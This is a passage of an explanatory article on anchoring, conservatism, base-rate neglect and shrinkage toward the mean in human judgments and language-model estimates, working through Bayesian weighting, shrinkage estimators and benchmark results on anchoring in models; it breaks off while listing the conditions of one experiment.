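# Anchoring and Shrinkage Toward the Mean in Language Model Estimates

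## What are anchoring, conservatism, base-rate neglect and shrinkage?

Anchoring, conservatism, base-rate neglect and shrinkage are four ways a numerical estimate can differ from what the evidence supports. Psychologists described all four in people long before anyone could ask the same questions of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People now ask these programs for prices, probabilities, doses and forecasts, and the answers can be wrong in any of the four ways.

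Suppose one in ten patients at a clinic has a certain infection, and a test comes back positive for 90 per cent of infected patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones. A patient who tests positive has a 50 per cent chance of being infected. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have the infection and 90 of those test positive, but so do 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave language models problems with these numbers.

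Anchoring is the pull of an estimate toward a number seen beforehand. If the user had first asked whether the chance was above or below 80 per cent, the model might answer 60 merely because 80 was in the text. Base-rate neglect is giving too little weight to the base rate, which is how common the outcome is before anyone looks at the particular case. Here the base rate is one in ten, and a model that underweighted it might answer 75, or even 90. Conservatism is giving too little weight to new evidence, here the positive test. It would leave the answer too close to the original 10 per cent, perhaps at 25. Shrinkage is the movement of an estimate from what the evidence alone suggests toward an average. If questions of this kind usually have answers near 20 per cent, the model's answer might move toward 20 for that reason alone.

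Researchers can rarely identify the cause of an error from a single wrong answer. An answer of 75 could come from base-rate neglect or from anchoring on the 80 in the prompt, and an answer of 25 could come from conservatism or from shrinkage, so researchers vary one part of a question at a time.

### How a language model produces a number

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. An answer of "50" is therefore one draw from a distribution in which "90" and "25" also had some probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token.

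The temperature setting affects what an experiment can detect. Suppose a model gives "50" a probability of 0.60 and "90" a probability of 0.40, and a high anchor changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. The average answer rises from 66 to 68, but at temperature zero the model prints 50 both times. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, used temperature zero to make their results repeatable. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked most of their models each question 100 times under a high anchor and 100 times under a low one, which gives two distributions of answers to compare. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) uses the probabilities directly, testing whether the probability-weighted average of the candidate numbers rises when a high anchor replaces a low one.

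Many models also write out reasoning before they give a number. The probabilities for the answer then depend partly on that reasoning, so a model that has just worked through the clinic problem with 1,000 imaginary patients draws its answer from a different distribution than one that answers immediately.

The distribution also depends on training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. It typically includes practice on instructions paired with good responses, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model according to people's preferences between answers. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, think human biases probably enter models through this process,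 since people supply the material throughout.

### Anchoring and the anchoring index

The classic demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

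An anchor can also be a number that people compute themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. They proposed that people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust upward from the partial result, but not far enough.

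To compare anchoring across questions and across models, researchers need a measure that does not depend on the units. The anchoring index divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{estimate under high anchor} - \text{estimate under low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

If the anchors are 50 and 150 and the mean estimates are 95 and 110, the anchoring index is (110 − 95)/(150 − 50), or 0.15. An index of 0 means the anchors have no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates differ by as much as the anchors do. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36. Huang, Bie and colleagues put the usual human range at about 0.4 to 0.6.

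Without an unanchored baseline, the index can't show whether one anchor had a stronger effect than the other. If the model in the example estimates 100 without an anchor, then the high anchor has pulled it a fifth of the way and the low anchor a tenth, and 0.15 is the average of the two. The index also depends on which anchors the experimenter picks. The same estimates of 95 and 110 under anchors of 0 and 1,000 would give an index of 0.015. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, addressed this by first collecting estimates from a separate group that saw no anchors. They then set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, so that "high" and "low" meant something similar for every quantity.

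Later versions differ enough that two published indices may not be comparable. Huang, Bie and colleagues use medians and drop any minus sign, so a model whose estimates move away from the anchors scores the same as one whose estimates move toward them. Jhang takes logarithms of the estimates and the anchors, so doubling a quantity counts as much as halving it. On that scale, the example above scores 0.13.

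Whether a positive index is an error depends on how informative the anchor is. Any movement toward a number from a wheel of fortune is a mistake, because the number carries no information about the United Nations, but someone unsure of the answer should move toward a knowledgeable colleague's estimate. Jhang distinguishes these cases by giving models identical numbers under two descriptions, as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and as figures from a reliable reference source.

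### Weighing the base rate against new evidence

Conservatism and base-rate neglect are errors of weighting, and one equation covers both. It works in odds, which are the probability of a thing divided by the probability of its opposite. A base rate of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. The strength of the new evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive test is 90 per cent probable for an infected patient and 10 per cent probable for a healthy one, so the ratio is 9. Bayes' rule, the theorem that fixes how a probability should change in the light of evidence, says to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. With logarithms the multiplication becomes an addition, and each term can carry a weight:

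$$\text{posterior log-odds} = a \times \text{log-odds of the base rate} + b \times \text{log likelihood ratio}$$

*Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* (Benjamin, 2019) traces this form to the economist David Grether. Bayes' rule sets both weights, *a* and *b*, to 1. Base-rate neglect means *a* is below 1, and conservatism means *b* is below 1.

In the clinic problem, the log-odds of the base rate are −2.20 and the log likelihood ratio is +2.20, so they sum to zero, which is a probability of 50 per cent. With *a* at 0.5, the sum is −1.10 + 2.20 = 1.10, which is odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. With *b* at 0.5, it is −2.20 + 1.10 = −1.10, or 25 per cent. The table also includes the other two base rates that Jhang uses with this test.

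| Base rate | Correct answer | Base-rate neglect (*a* = 0.5) | Conservatism (*b* = 0.5) | Both weights at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 3% | 23% |
| 10% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 79% | 85% | 56% | 66% |

Base-rate neglect raises every answer here and conservatism lowers every answer, though the directions would be reversed if the condition were common and the test negative. Because the two errors can push the same estimate in opposite directions, an experiment that finds one has not found the other. Halving both weights halves the final log-odds, which moves the answer toward 50 per cent from either side, so 8 rises to 23 and 79 falls to 66. The correct answer to the clinic problem is already 50, so a model that halves both weights still gets it exactly right, and a tester who used only that problem would miss the error.

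To recover the weights, Jhang keeps the test fixed and varies the base rate. The weight *a* is then the slope of the line relating the log-odds of the answers to the log-odds of the base rate. The weight *b* affects the level of the line but not its slope, so Jhang interprets the slope together with the intercept and the size of the error.

The human experiments on conservatism isolate *b* by starting from even odds. In an example that Benjamin takes from the psychologist Ward Edwards, one urn holds 70 per cent red poker chips and 30 per cent blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that it is the mostly red urn at 70 or 80 per cent, but the correct answer is 97. Because the two urns were equally likely before the draw, the base-rate term is zero and *a* drops out, so people's usual answers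 imply a *b* between 0.25 and 0.41.

That fits the rule of thumb in Edwards's *Conservatism in human information processing* (published online in 2013) that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should. Phillips and Edwards had already found across three experiments in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (1966) that participants usually moved less from their starting probability than Bayes' theorem requires.

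The best-known experiment on base rates is in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told 85 people that a set of personality sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that the numbers were reversed. Both groups read the same five sketches and judged the probability of each man's profession. By Bayes' rule, the odds on "engineer" should have been 5.44 times higher in the second group for every sketch. The first group's average answer was 50 per cent. If that was right, the second group's average should have been about 84 per cent, but it was 55, which corresponds to an *a* of only about 0.12 if one treats each average as a single person's answer.

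One sketch, of a well-liked man named Dick, contained nothing relevant to his job. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the evidence term is zero and the answer should have been the base rate. The median answer was 50 per cent in both groups, which puts *a* at zero. When given no sketch, people correctly answered 30 and 70 per cent, so they understood the base rates but stopped using them once they had a sketch to read.

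These results are consistent if the prior and the evidence have separate weights, as Benjamin points out, though they look contradictory if one asks only whether people update too little or too much. Pooling the urn-type experiments, Benjamin estimates *b* at 0.20 overall and 0.38 where researchers paid for accuracy, and *a* at 0.60 overall and 0.43 with payment, so people underweight both the prior and the evidence. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, interpret the earlier research the same way and add that the pattern varies by person and situation.

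The weights are not constants of human nature, though. Benjamin finds that *b* averages 0.70 after a single observation and falls as samples grow, and that it can exceed 1 when the two hypotheses predict nearly the same evidence. Someone with an *a* of 0.60 and a *b* of 0.70 would answer the clinic problem with 55 per cent, which is close to correct and for the wrong reasons. (Benjamin calls the pattern "underinference" and keeps "conservatism" for one theory of why it occurs, but the wider literature often uses conservatism for the pattern itself.)

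### Compression and shrinkage

Shrinkage has an older history in the study of perception. When people judge a range of sizes, durations or distances, they overestimate the small ones and underestimate the large ones, a pattern called compression. *Magnitude Estimation with Noisy Integrators Linked by an Adaptive Reference* lists its traditional names, among them regression to the mean, central tendency and Vierordt's law, and notes that the effect is similar across the senses. *Conceptually plausible Bayesian inference in interval timing* describes early work by Hollingworth, which found that when people reproduce durations, their reproductions drift toward the mean of the durations they have experienced. *A Bayesian Perspective on Accumulation in the Magnitude System* found compression for size, duration and number in the same participants, with the strongest effect for size.

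A simple model in *Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases* shows how shrinkage produces the pattern. The response is a weighted average of the stimulus *x* and the mean of all the stimuli:

$$y = w\,x + (1 - w)\,\bar{x}$$

With a mean of 50 and a *w* of 0.8, a true value of 10 yields a response of 18 and a true value of 90 yields 82. Plotted against the true values, the responses lie on a line with a slope of 0.8. The shortfall from a slope of 1, here 0.2, measures the compression. The formula also predicts that the response to a stimulus will depend on the other stimuli presented. For example, a one-second tone should seem longer than it is when most of the other tones are longer, and shorter when most are shorter. Experiments with overlapping ranges find this kind of dependence.

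In case-based shrinkage, a person's estimate is pulled toward the average of the few similar cases that come to mind, rather than the average of everything they have encountered. *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation* explains that a pull toward the mean can lower the overall error when individual measurements are noisy.

People can also shrink their estimates too little. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which participants read accounts of a student teacher's practice lesson. Some rated the lesson as a percentile, while others predicted the teacher's standing five years later. One lesson is weak evidence about a career, so the predictions should have stayed much closer to the average than the ratings did, but the two sets of judgments were identical. People compress their estimates of durations yet fail to moderate these forecasts, so compression in one kind of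 task is a poor guide to another.

Compression can also arise without any pull toward a typical value. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for values that they thought had 9 to 1 odds of falling on a given side of the truth, then asked a second group to state the odds for those same values. The second group's median was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring, either on even odds or on the value in the question. Underweighting base rates and evidence equally produces the same compression, as the last column of the table shows. These causes differ in the point toward which the answers converge. A model with both weights at 0.5 leaves a correct answer of 50 per cent unchanged, whereas a model drawn toward a typical answer of 20 per cent would lower it.

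## When is it right to pull an estimate toward the mean?

Pulling an estimate toward the mean is right when the evidence is noisy and the case belongs to a group with a known average. How far to pull it depends on how noisy the evidence is and how much the group's members differ.

### The best estimate from a noisy measurement

Suppose a shop's parcels weigh 100 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 20 grams. The shop has a poor scale, whose errors average zero and also have a standard deviation of 20 grams. A parcel reads 140. The weighted average used earlier to describe compression can be rewritten as

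$$\text{estimate} = m + w(x - m)$$

where *x* is the reading, *m* is the average weight and *w* is the weight on the reading. With *w* at 1 the shop believes the scale, and with *w* at 0 it ignores the scale and always answers 100.

If the true weight is θ and the scale's error is *e*, the reading is θ + *e*, and the estimate misses the truth by *we* − (1 − *w*)(θ − *m*). The scale's errors are unrelated to the true weights, so the average squared error over many parcels is

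$$\text{mean squared error} = (1-w)^2 \times \text{prior variance} + w^2 \times \text{noise variance}$$

The prior variance is the variance of the true weights. The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences between parcels, and the second is the cost of trusting the scale's mistakes. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best compromise:

$$w = \frac{\text{prior variance}}{\text{prior variance} + \text{noise variance}}$$

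Here both variances are 400, so *w* is 0.5 and the best estimate is 120. Compared with using the raw readings, this halves the mean squared error from 400 to 200 and reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error from 20 grams to about 14. If the true weights and the scale's errors both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the same answer, and no other way of using the reading does better on average.

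Shrinkage makes the estimates worse for some parcels. One that truly weighs 160 grams gets an average estimate of 130, and its expected squared error rises from 400 to 1,000. Shrinkage reduces expected squared error only for parcels within about 35 grams of the average, but if the weights follow a bell curve, 92 per cent of parcels are in that range.

The shop needed to know the average and the spread in advance. In 1961 James and Stein showed that shrinkage can pay even without that knowledge, as Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, recounts. Take three or more unknown quantities and one independent measurement of each, all with a noise variance of 1. Their rule multiplies every measurement by

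$$1 - \frac{n-2}{S}$$

where *n* is the number of measurements and *S* is the sum of their squares. The total expected squared error is always lower than with the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. The data set the amount of shrinkage, since widely scattered measurements make *S* large and leave the estimates nearly alone. The guarantee is for the total, though, and any single estimate can get worse.

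Efron also gives an example in which the James–Stein rule shrinks too much. Researchers compared the activity of 6,033 genes in prostate cancer patients and control subjects. The rule multiplies each measured difference by 0.224, so a measurement of 4 shrinks to about 0.9. A more flexible method, which allows for most genes showing almost no difference and a few showing a large one, shrinks the same measurement only to 2.6. Shrinkage that assumes the true differences follow a single bell curve can hide the unusual cases that the researchers were looking for.

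### Shrinking damage awards on purpose

American juries get very little guidance on how much to award for pain and suffering, so their awards are hard to predict. Bavli and Chen (2017), in *Shrinkage Estimation in the Adjudication of Civil Damage Claims*, work out what would happen if a court treated each award as a noisy measurement and shrank it toward the average award in comparable cases. They define the correct award as the average over many imagined retrials of the same case, with different juries, judges and lawyers, and the noise as the variation between those retrials.

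One of their examples uses an experiment in which mock jurors read about a broken back and gave awards averaging about $3 million, with a standard deviation of about $4 million. Suppose that $3 million is correct, and that awards in comparable cases average $4 million with a standard deviation of $2 million. The formula gives a weight of 0.2 to the jury's figure and 0.8 to the comparison average. This makes the award $800,000 too high on average, but cuts the expected squared error by 92 per cent because the award varies much less.

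The comparison cases don't have to match perfectly. If they average $8 million with a standard deviation of $4 million, the expected squared error still falls by 36 per cent. But if the standard deviation is only $2 million, the expected squared error rises by about 4 per cent, because the formula gives more weight to tightly clustered awards even when their average is wrong.

The main difficulty is therefore choosing the comparison cases. Bavli and Chen discuss a lawsuit over a jail inmate who died by hanging. The plaintiff cited awards of $600,000 to $1 million from cases in which the suffering had lasted for hours instead of minutes. The defendant considered only other prison suicides and concluded that anything above $5,000 would be excessive. Judge Posner rejected both sets and thought the parties should have looked at other deaths by asphyxiation, such as drownings. Similarly, pulling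 a language model's estimate toward a typical value helps only if that value is typical of the right group.

Bavli and Chen take no position on whether courts should shrink awards, and note that courts generally may not replace a jury's award with a formula's output. A court could instead tell jurors about earlier awards. There is good evidence that this makes awards less variable, but when they wrote, experiments were still testing whether jurors weight the information as the formula would.

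### Why a good estimator can look biased

Even the best possible estimator produces a slope below 1 when a line is fitted to its estimates plotted against the true values. Such a slope indicates compression, so the estimator fails this natural check for bias. In the parcel example, the covariance between the estimates and the true weights is *w* times the prior variance, and dividing by the prior variance gives a slope of *w*, or 0.5.

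The result is different with the axes swapped. To regress the truth on the estimates, one divides the same covariance by the variance of the estimates:

$$\text{slope of truth on estimates} = \frac{w \times \text{prior variance}}{w^2 \times (\text{prior variance} + \text{noise variance})}$$

With the best *w*, this is exactly 1. Parcels that weigh 140 grams get estimates that average 120, so heavy parcels look underestimated. But parcels with an estimate of 120 do weigh 120 grams on average. Someone who has only the estimate, as people asking for one usually do, has no reason to adjust it.

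The table shows both slopes for four choices of *w*.

| Weight on the reading (*w*) | Slope of estimates on truth | Slope of truth on estimates | Typical error (grams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 20.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 15.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 14.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 15.8 |

The raw readings look perfect when plotted against the truth, yet they have the largest errors. With a weight of 0.75, the estimates look too cautious in one regression and too extreme in the other. Psychologists found the same puzzle in probability judgments. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev and colleagues, 1994) reports that studies generally found underconfidence when they analysed people's judgments as a function of the objective probability. Studies that start from the stated confidence commonly find overconfidence. When people report 90 per cent confidence, they are typically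 right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Random error in the judgments can contribute to both findings.

Machine learning models show the compressed slope too. Ting (2026) trained a linear regression and a small neural network to learn the line *y* = 2*x* from noisy values of *x* in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*. For both models, the slope of the predictions against the true values followed the formula for *w*. It was about 0.9 when the spread of the true values was three times the noise, and 0.5 when the two were equal. Using a more complex model did not help, and more data would not have helped either.

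Ting treats this as a bias and offers a method to remove it, which makes sense for astronomers who want to know the true relationship between two physical quantities. But when predicting *y* from one equally noisy reading of *x*, the flatter slope gives a smaller average squared error than the true slope of 2.

### Three tests that can show an error

Since compression against the truth doesn't prove that an estimator is wrong, researchers need other evidence, and there are three ways to get it.

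Researchers can give the estimator an input that is known exactly. The noise variance is then zero, so *w* should be 1 and any pull of that input toward the mean is a mistake. Riccio, Maturo and Brezeanu (2026), in *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights*, state a food's weight in the prompt and ask for its energy content. A model's estimate of the calories per gram may still be uncertain, and shrinking it toward the average for similar foods may be sensible. But this would change the answers for all portions of that food by the same factor, so doubling the weight should still double the estimate.

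They can also regress the truth on the estimates. A slope above 1 means too much shrinkage and a slope below 1 means too little. This test only works if the test questions resemble the ones the estimator normally gets. If a tester picked parcels with a standard deviation of 40 grams instead of the usual 20, the shop's rule would give a slope of 1.6 and appear to shrink too much, even though it is right for the shop's usual parcels. A slope of 1 doesn't mean that the estimates are accurate, because a much worse scale with the right amount of shrinkage would also give a slope of 1.

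The remaining option is to improve the evidence and see whether the pull weakens. If the shop buys a scale with a standard deviation of 10 grams, *w* rises to 0.8 and a reading of 140 should give an estimate of 132. An estimator that still gives 120 is making an error. This test doesn't require knowing the right prior, because better evidence should weaken the pull under any prior.

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested nine language models on estimating quantities such as the ratio of two line lengths or the straight-line distance across a maze, from text, images or both. They fitted the shrinkage formula to the answers. Because they regard regression to the mean as insufficient evidence of Bayesian estimation, they then blurred the images and checked whether the weight on the prior increased. It generally did in the more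 accurate models.

Their score is lenient because it records only the direction of the change and gives full credit to a model whose weight doesn't move at all. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model shrinks by the right amount. Some of the score also comes from prompts describing the data as noisy and asking the model to behave like a Bayesian observer, which partly tests whether it follows instructions. A separate check on how models combine text and images found a clearer failure. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect at the maze task from text and much worse from images, but it gave the image too much weight when it had both.

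### When an anchor deserves some weight

The same reasoning applies to anchors. The shop's estimate of 120 grams has an error variance of 200. Suppose a colleague weighs the parcel on a separate scale of the same quality, with an error variance of 400, and gets 160. The best combined estimate gives the new reading a weight of 200/(200 + 400), or one third, and comes to 133. If the colleague had got 80, it would have been 107. The anchoring index is therefore one third, even though the readings were combined correctly.

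Most numbers in ordinary conversation are more like the colleague's reading than like a random number. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) points out that people normally expect a speaker to be cooperative and relevant. Someone who asks whether a quantity is above or below a certain value has probably picked a value that seems plausible to them, so the value is a clue to the answer. It may even be more accurate than the listener's own estimate. In one experiment, people's estimates of the year of Attila the Hun's defeat averaged 953.5 without an anchor, and the anchors were usually closer to the correct year, 451.

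An informative anchor can also make estimates less accurate even when the model reasons correctly. In one condition, Ma and colleagues gave models a deliberately misleading range for ten earlier observations, and the models' errors grew. The prompt presented the range as real data, so some movement toward it was reasonable.

Lieder and colleagues extend a weaker version of the argument to Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. Participants might have assumed that the experimenter would skip any number that made the answer obvious, which would make even a random number seem plausible. The argument fails without that assumption. When a number is described in a prompt as random and unrelated to the question, it was equally likely to come up whatever the true answer is, so by Bayes' rule it should not change the estimate.

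People's anchoring probably doesn't follow this logic. When 316 participants rolled a die to get a price and then valued a bottle of wine, the price had no detectable effect, which fits the logic. But *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023) describes an online experiment that varied how much participants learned about how the anchor was set. The researchers expected more information to weaken the anchor's effect, but it strengthened the effect.

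Lieder and colleagues give a second defence of anchoring, which doesn't require the anchor to be informative. In their model, a person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers small changes, usually accepting those that make the estimate more plausible. With enough steps, the starting point no longer affects the estimate. But each step takes time, and later steps remove less error than earlier ones. In a simplified example, suppose an anchor is 80 units from the right answer and each step halves the distance. The first four steps remove 40, 20, 10 and 5 units of error. If the person would accept up to 6 more units of error to save the time a step takes, the best policy is to stop after three, with the estimate still 10 units too close to the anchor.

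The model reproduces ten findings about human anchoring, including the larger bias when people are distracted or know little about the quantity, but the fit is loose in places. For one experiment on payment for accuracy, the fitted number of steps rose from 5 without payment to 1,000 with it, and the model predicted a 42 per cent fall in anchoring when the actual fall was 8 per cent. Lieder and colleagues conclude that adjustment is a rational use of limited resources. They leave open whether people choose their anchors rationally, but suggest that reusing the only number in mind may be quicker than thinking of a better one.

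A number the estimator has been told is random could therefore still defensibly affect the estimate, if it served as an easy starting point and the estimator didn't have time to adjust fully away from it. Stopping early saves effort but doesn't make the estimate more accurate. To apply this defence to a language model, one would need evidence that the model's estimates start near the anchor and move away with more computation, and that avoiding the extra computation is worth the larger error. For a drug dose, a few more seconds of computation would almost always be justified.

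## Do irrelevant numbers move the estimates of language models?

Irrelevant numbers move the estimates of language models, strongly in some small models and much less in the best recent ones. When Jhang told models that a number came from a random generator, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, still moved its estimates almost all the way to that number. The average effect was small in OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. But part of that difference may only reflect which answers each model already knew.

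### Two ways to plant a number

Psychologists developed two ways to present an anchor, and researchers now use both on language models. In semantic priming, researchers ask the model whether the answer is above or below the anchor before they ask for an estimate. Huang and colleagues use this method for part of SynAnchors, their set of test questions. For example, they ask how many fjords there are in Norway and add, "Is it higher or lower than 2500?" The model must reply with only "Higher" or "Lower". They then repeat the question without the anchor in a follow-up message, and the model gives a number. The earlier exchange is still in the text the model processes, so the 2500 can affect the estimate.

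In numerical priming, the prompt just includes a number unrelated to the question. One SynAnchors prompt begins with "The slot machine stopped on 114" and continues with a question about a pelican's weight in kilograms. The experimenters compare the model's answers with its answers to the same question without the slot machine sentence.

A number from a slot machine carries no information about pelicans, so any movement toward 114 is an error. The fjord prompt is less clear-cut because it doesn't give the source of the 2500, which could reasonably be treated as weak evidence when a model's estimate is uncertain.

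The instructions in SynAnchors also tell the model to be concise, avoid full sentences and never refuse. A model that would normally respond "I don't know" therefore has to guess. Only reasoning models can still work the answer out, because they generate a long chain of reasoning before the visible answer.

### Results on SynAnchors

Huang and colleagues wanted questions whose answers models would have to estimate rather than recall. People wrote a few seed questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated many more in the same style. Human annotators kept those that met criteria including a verifiable answer and unfamiliarity to common models. The annotators also looked up the true values on the web and gave DeepSeek-R1 feedback for further rounds. The final dataset has 60 questions for semantic priming and 40 for numerical priming, with ten topics in each set. The semantic set includes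 everyday decisions as well as facts.

A semantic question counts as anchored if the answers under the high and low anchors differ significantly and the anchoring index is above 0.4, the bottom of the human range. A numerical question counts as anchored if the unrelated number changes the answer significantly and by more than 20 per cent on average. The table shows the results for all eleven models, the last two of which are reasoning models.

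| Model | Anchoring index (semantic) | Semantic questions anchored | Numerical questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 59% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 39% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
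| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Six of the eleven models have an index within or above the human range of 0.4 to 0.6. Larger models generally have lower indices, and the two reasoning models have the lowest. Anchoring falls much more on the numerical questions, where the number is plainly irrelevant, than on the semantic ones. The share of semantic questions that count as anchored falls from about half in the smallest models to about a third in the reasoning models, while the share of numerical questions falls from two thirds in Llama-3.2-1B to 5 per cent (two questions out of 40) in Qwen3-235B. The slot machine and similar distractions therefore had little effect on the stronger models, and most of their remaining anchoring was to numbers that someone might have chosen for a reason.

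The shares understate how many questions moved at all, because a semantic question with a significant shift and an index of 0.35 doesn't count as anchored. The measure of change for numerical questions overstates movement, because it ignores direction and picks up random variation. Suppose a model says that a pelican weighs 6 kilograms half the time and 9 kilograms half the time, with or without the slot machine. Pairing its answers at random gives an average change of 21 per cent, which is enough to pass the threshold with no anchoring at all. The significance test should usually catch such cases, so the shares in the last column are more trustworthy than the average changes behind them.

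DeepSeek-R1, which had the lowest index, may also have had an advantage because it wrote the candidate questions. That can't fully explain the reasoning models' good results, though, because Qwen3-235B did almost as well on the semantic questions and better on the numerical ones. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied anchoring in simulated price negotiations, and Jhang notes that the reasoning models anchored less there too.

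Famous anchoring experiments may appear in models' training data, so models could reproduce the published results from memory. *Anchors in the Machine* reduced this risk by adding new questions and new pairs of anchors to the well-known ones. Across six open-source models, the anchors mostly pulled the answer probabilities in the expected direction, but the size of the effect varied widely between models.

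Models differed even more sharply in a pricing experiment. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* ran each model 20 times under each of two anchoring conditions, for 200 queries in total, which implies five models. The anchoring index was 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. The other models gave the same answer in every run, regardless of the anchor.

That result is weaker evidence of immunity to anchoring than it seems. Twenty identical answers provide little more information than one, and the experiment covered a single pricing scenario. An anchor can also shift a model's answer probabilities without changing the answer it prints, for example at temperature zero. This is especially likely with prices, which tend to fall on a few conventional figures.

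### Why a known answer cannot test anchoring

A model that knows the answer to a question will give that answer whatever number it has just seen, even if it anchors strongly when it has to estimate. Such questions therefore can't show whether a model resists anchoring.

The rule for combining two readings of a parcel's weight shows why, since an estimator moves less toward an outside number when its own error variance is smaller. Suppose a model wrongly treats random numbers as measurements with an error variance of 400. If the model's own estimate also has an error variance of 400, it will move halfway toward the random number, which gives an anchoring index of 0.5. If its own error variance is 100, the index will be 0.2, and if it knows the answer exactly, the index will be 0, even though the model makes the same mistake each time.

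An anchoring index of 1 may be reasonable when a model knows nothing about the question. If the anchor is the only number available and the prompt doesn't call it random, repeating it may be the best the model can do.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found that the same model can appear unaffected by anchors or completely anchored, depending on the questions. On general-knowledge questions, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of exactly zero. On questions about invented commodities, which the model could not have read about, the median was between 0.90 and 1.01.

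Bose also varied the instructions. Some prompts told the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring, while others presented the same questions as routine estimation. Some gave it an agreeable or a sceptical personality. The anchoring index for known facts stayed at zero under all of these instructions. For invented quantities, when the model had no assigned personality, the index rose slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01, if the prompt named the experiment. By contrast, in Bose's textbook version of a famous conformity experiment, gpt-oss-120b without a personality went along with a wrong majority in 83 per cent of trials when the prompt named the experiment, and in none when it didn't. The anchoring results are therefore unlikely to come from the model imitating how people behave in anchoring experiments.

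A median of zero allows for some anchoring, because it only means that the estimate for the typical question didn't move. The model also didn't always repeat the anchor when asked about invented quantities. In 3 to 4 per cent of cases, the anchor was implausibly small and the model gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

Bose considers the high index on invented quantities arguably rational, since the anchor was the only information available. People usually know something about the answer and rely partly on the anchor, and gpt-oss-120b seems to lack this middle ground. Bose's questions can't establish that, however, because they ask about quantities that are either well known or invented. Testing it would require questions about quantities the model partly knows.

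Measuring the model's confidence would also help. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, and that less confident models can be swayed even when they are accurate. Screening out the questions a model answers correctly would therefore leave in some that it answers wrongly but too confidently for an anchor to work.

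This complicates the finding that larger models anchor less. A larger model usually knows more, so its index on a fixed set of questions can fall even if it is no better at ignoring irrelevant numbers. Huang and colleagues ran tests to check that models had no prior knowledge of the SynAnchors questions. But a model can estimate an answer well without having memorised it, and GPT-4o can probably estimate most quantities better than a model with one billion parameters. The questions are also public, so later models may know more of the answers.

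### The same number from a random generator and a reliable source

Jhang's study, from late 2026, includes a check for known answers and tests whether a model distinguishes a random number from an informative one. It covers five kinds of bias, and Experiment A tests anchoring. Jhang published the hypotheses and the rules for analysing the data on 22 October 2026, before collecting the main results. Such preregistration keeps a researcher from picking the analysis that gives the most striking result.

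The experiment has 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 that Jhang wrote. For each question, the high anchor is the true answer multiplied by 1.5 and the low anchor is the true answer divided by 1.5. If the truth is 900, the anchors are 1,350 and 600. Each model gets every question in five versions:

- without an anchor;
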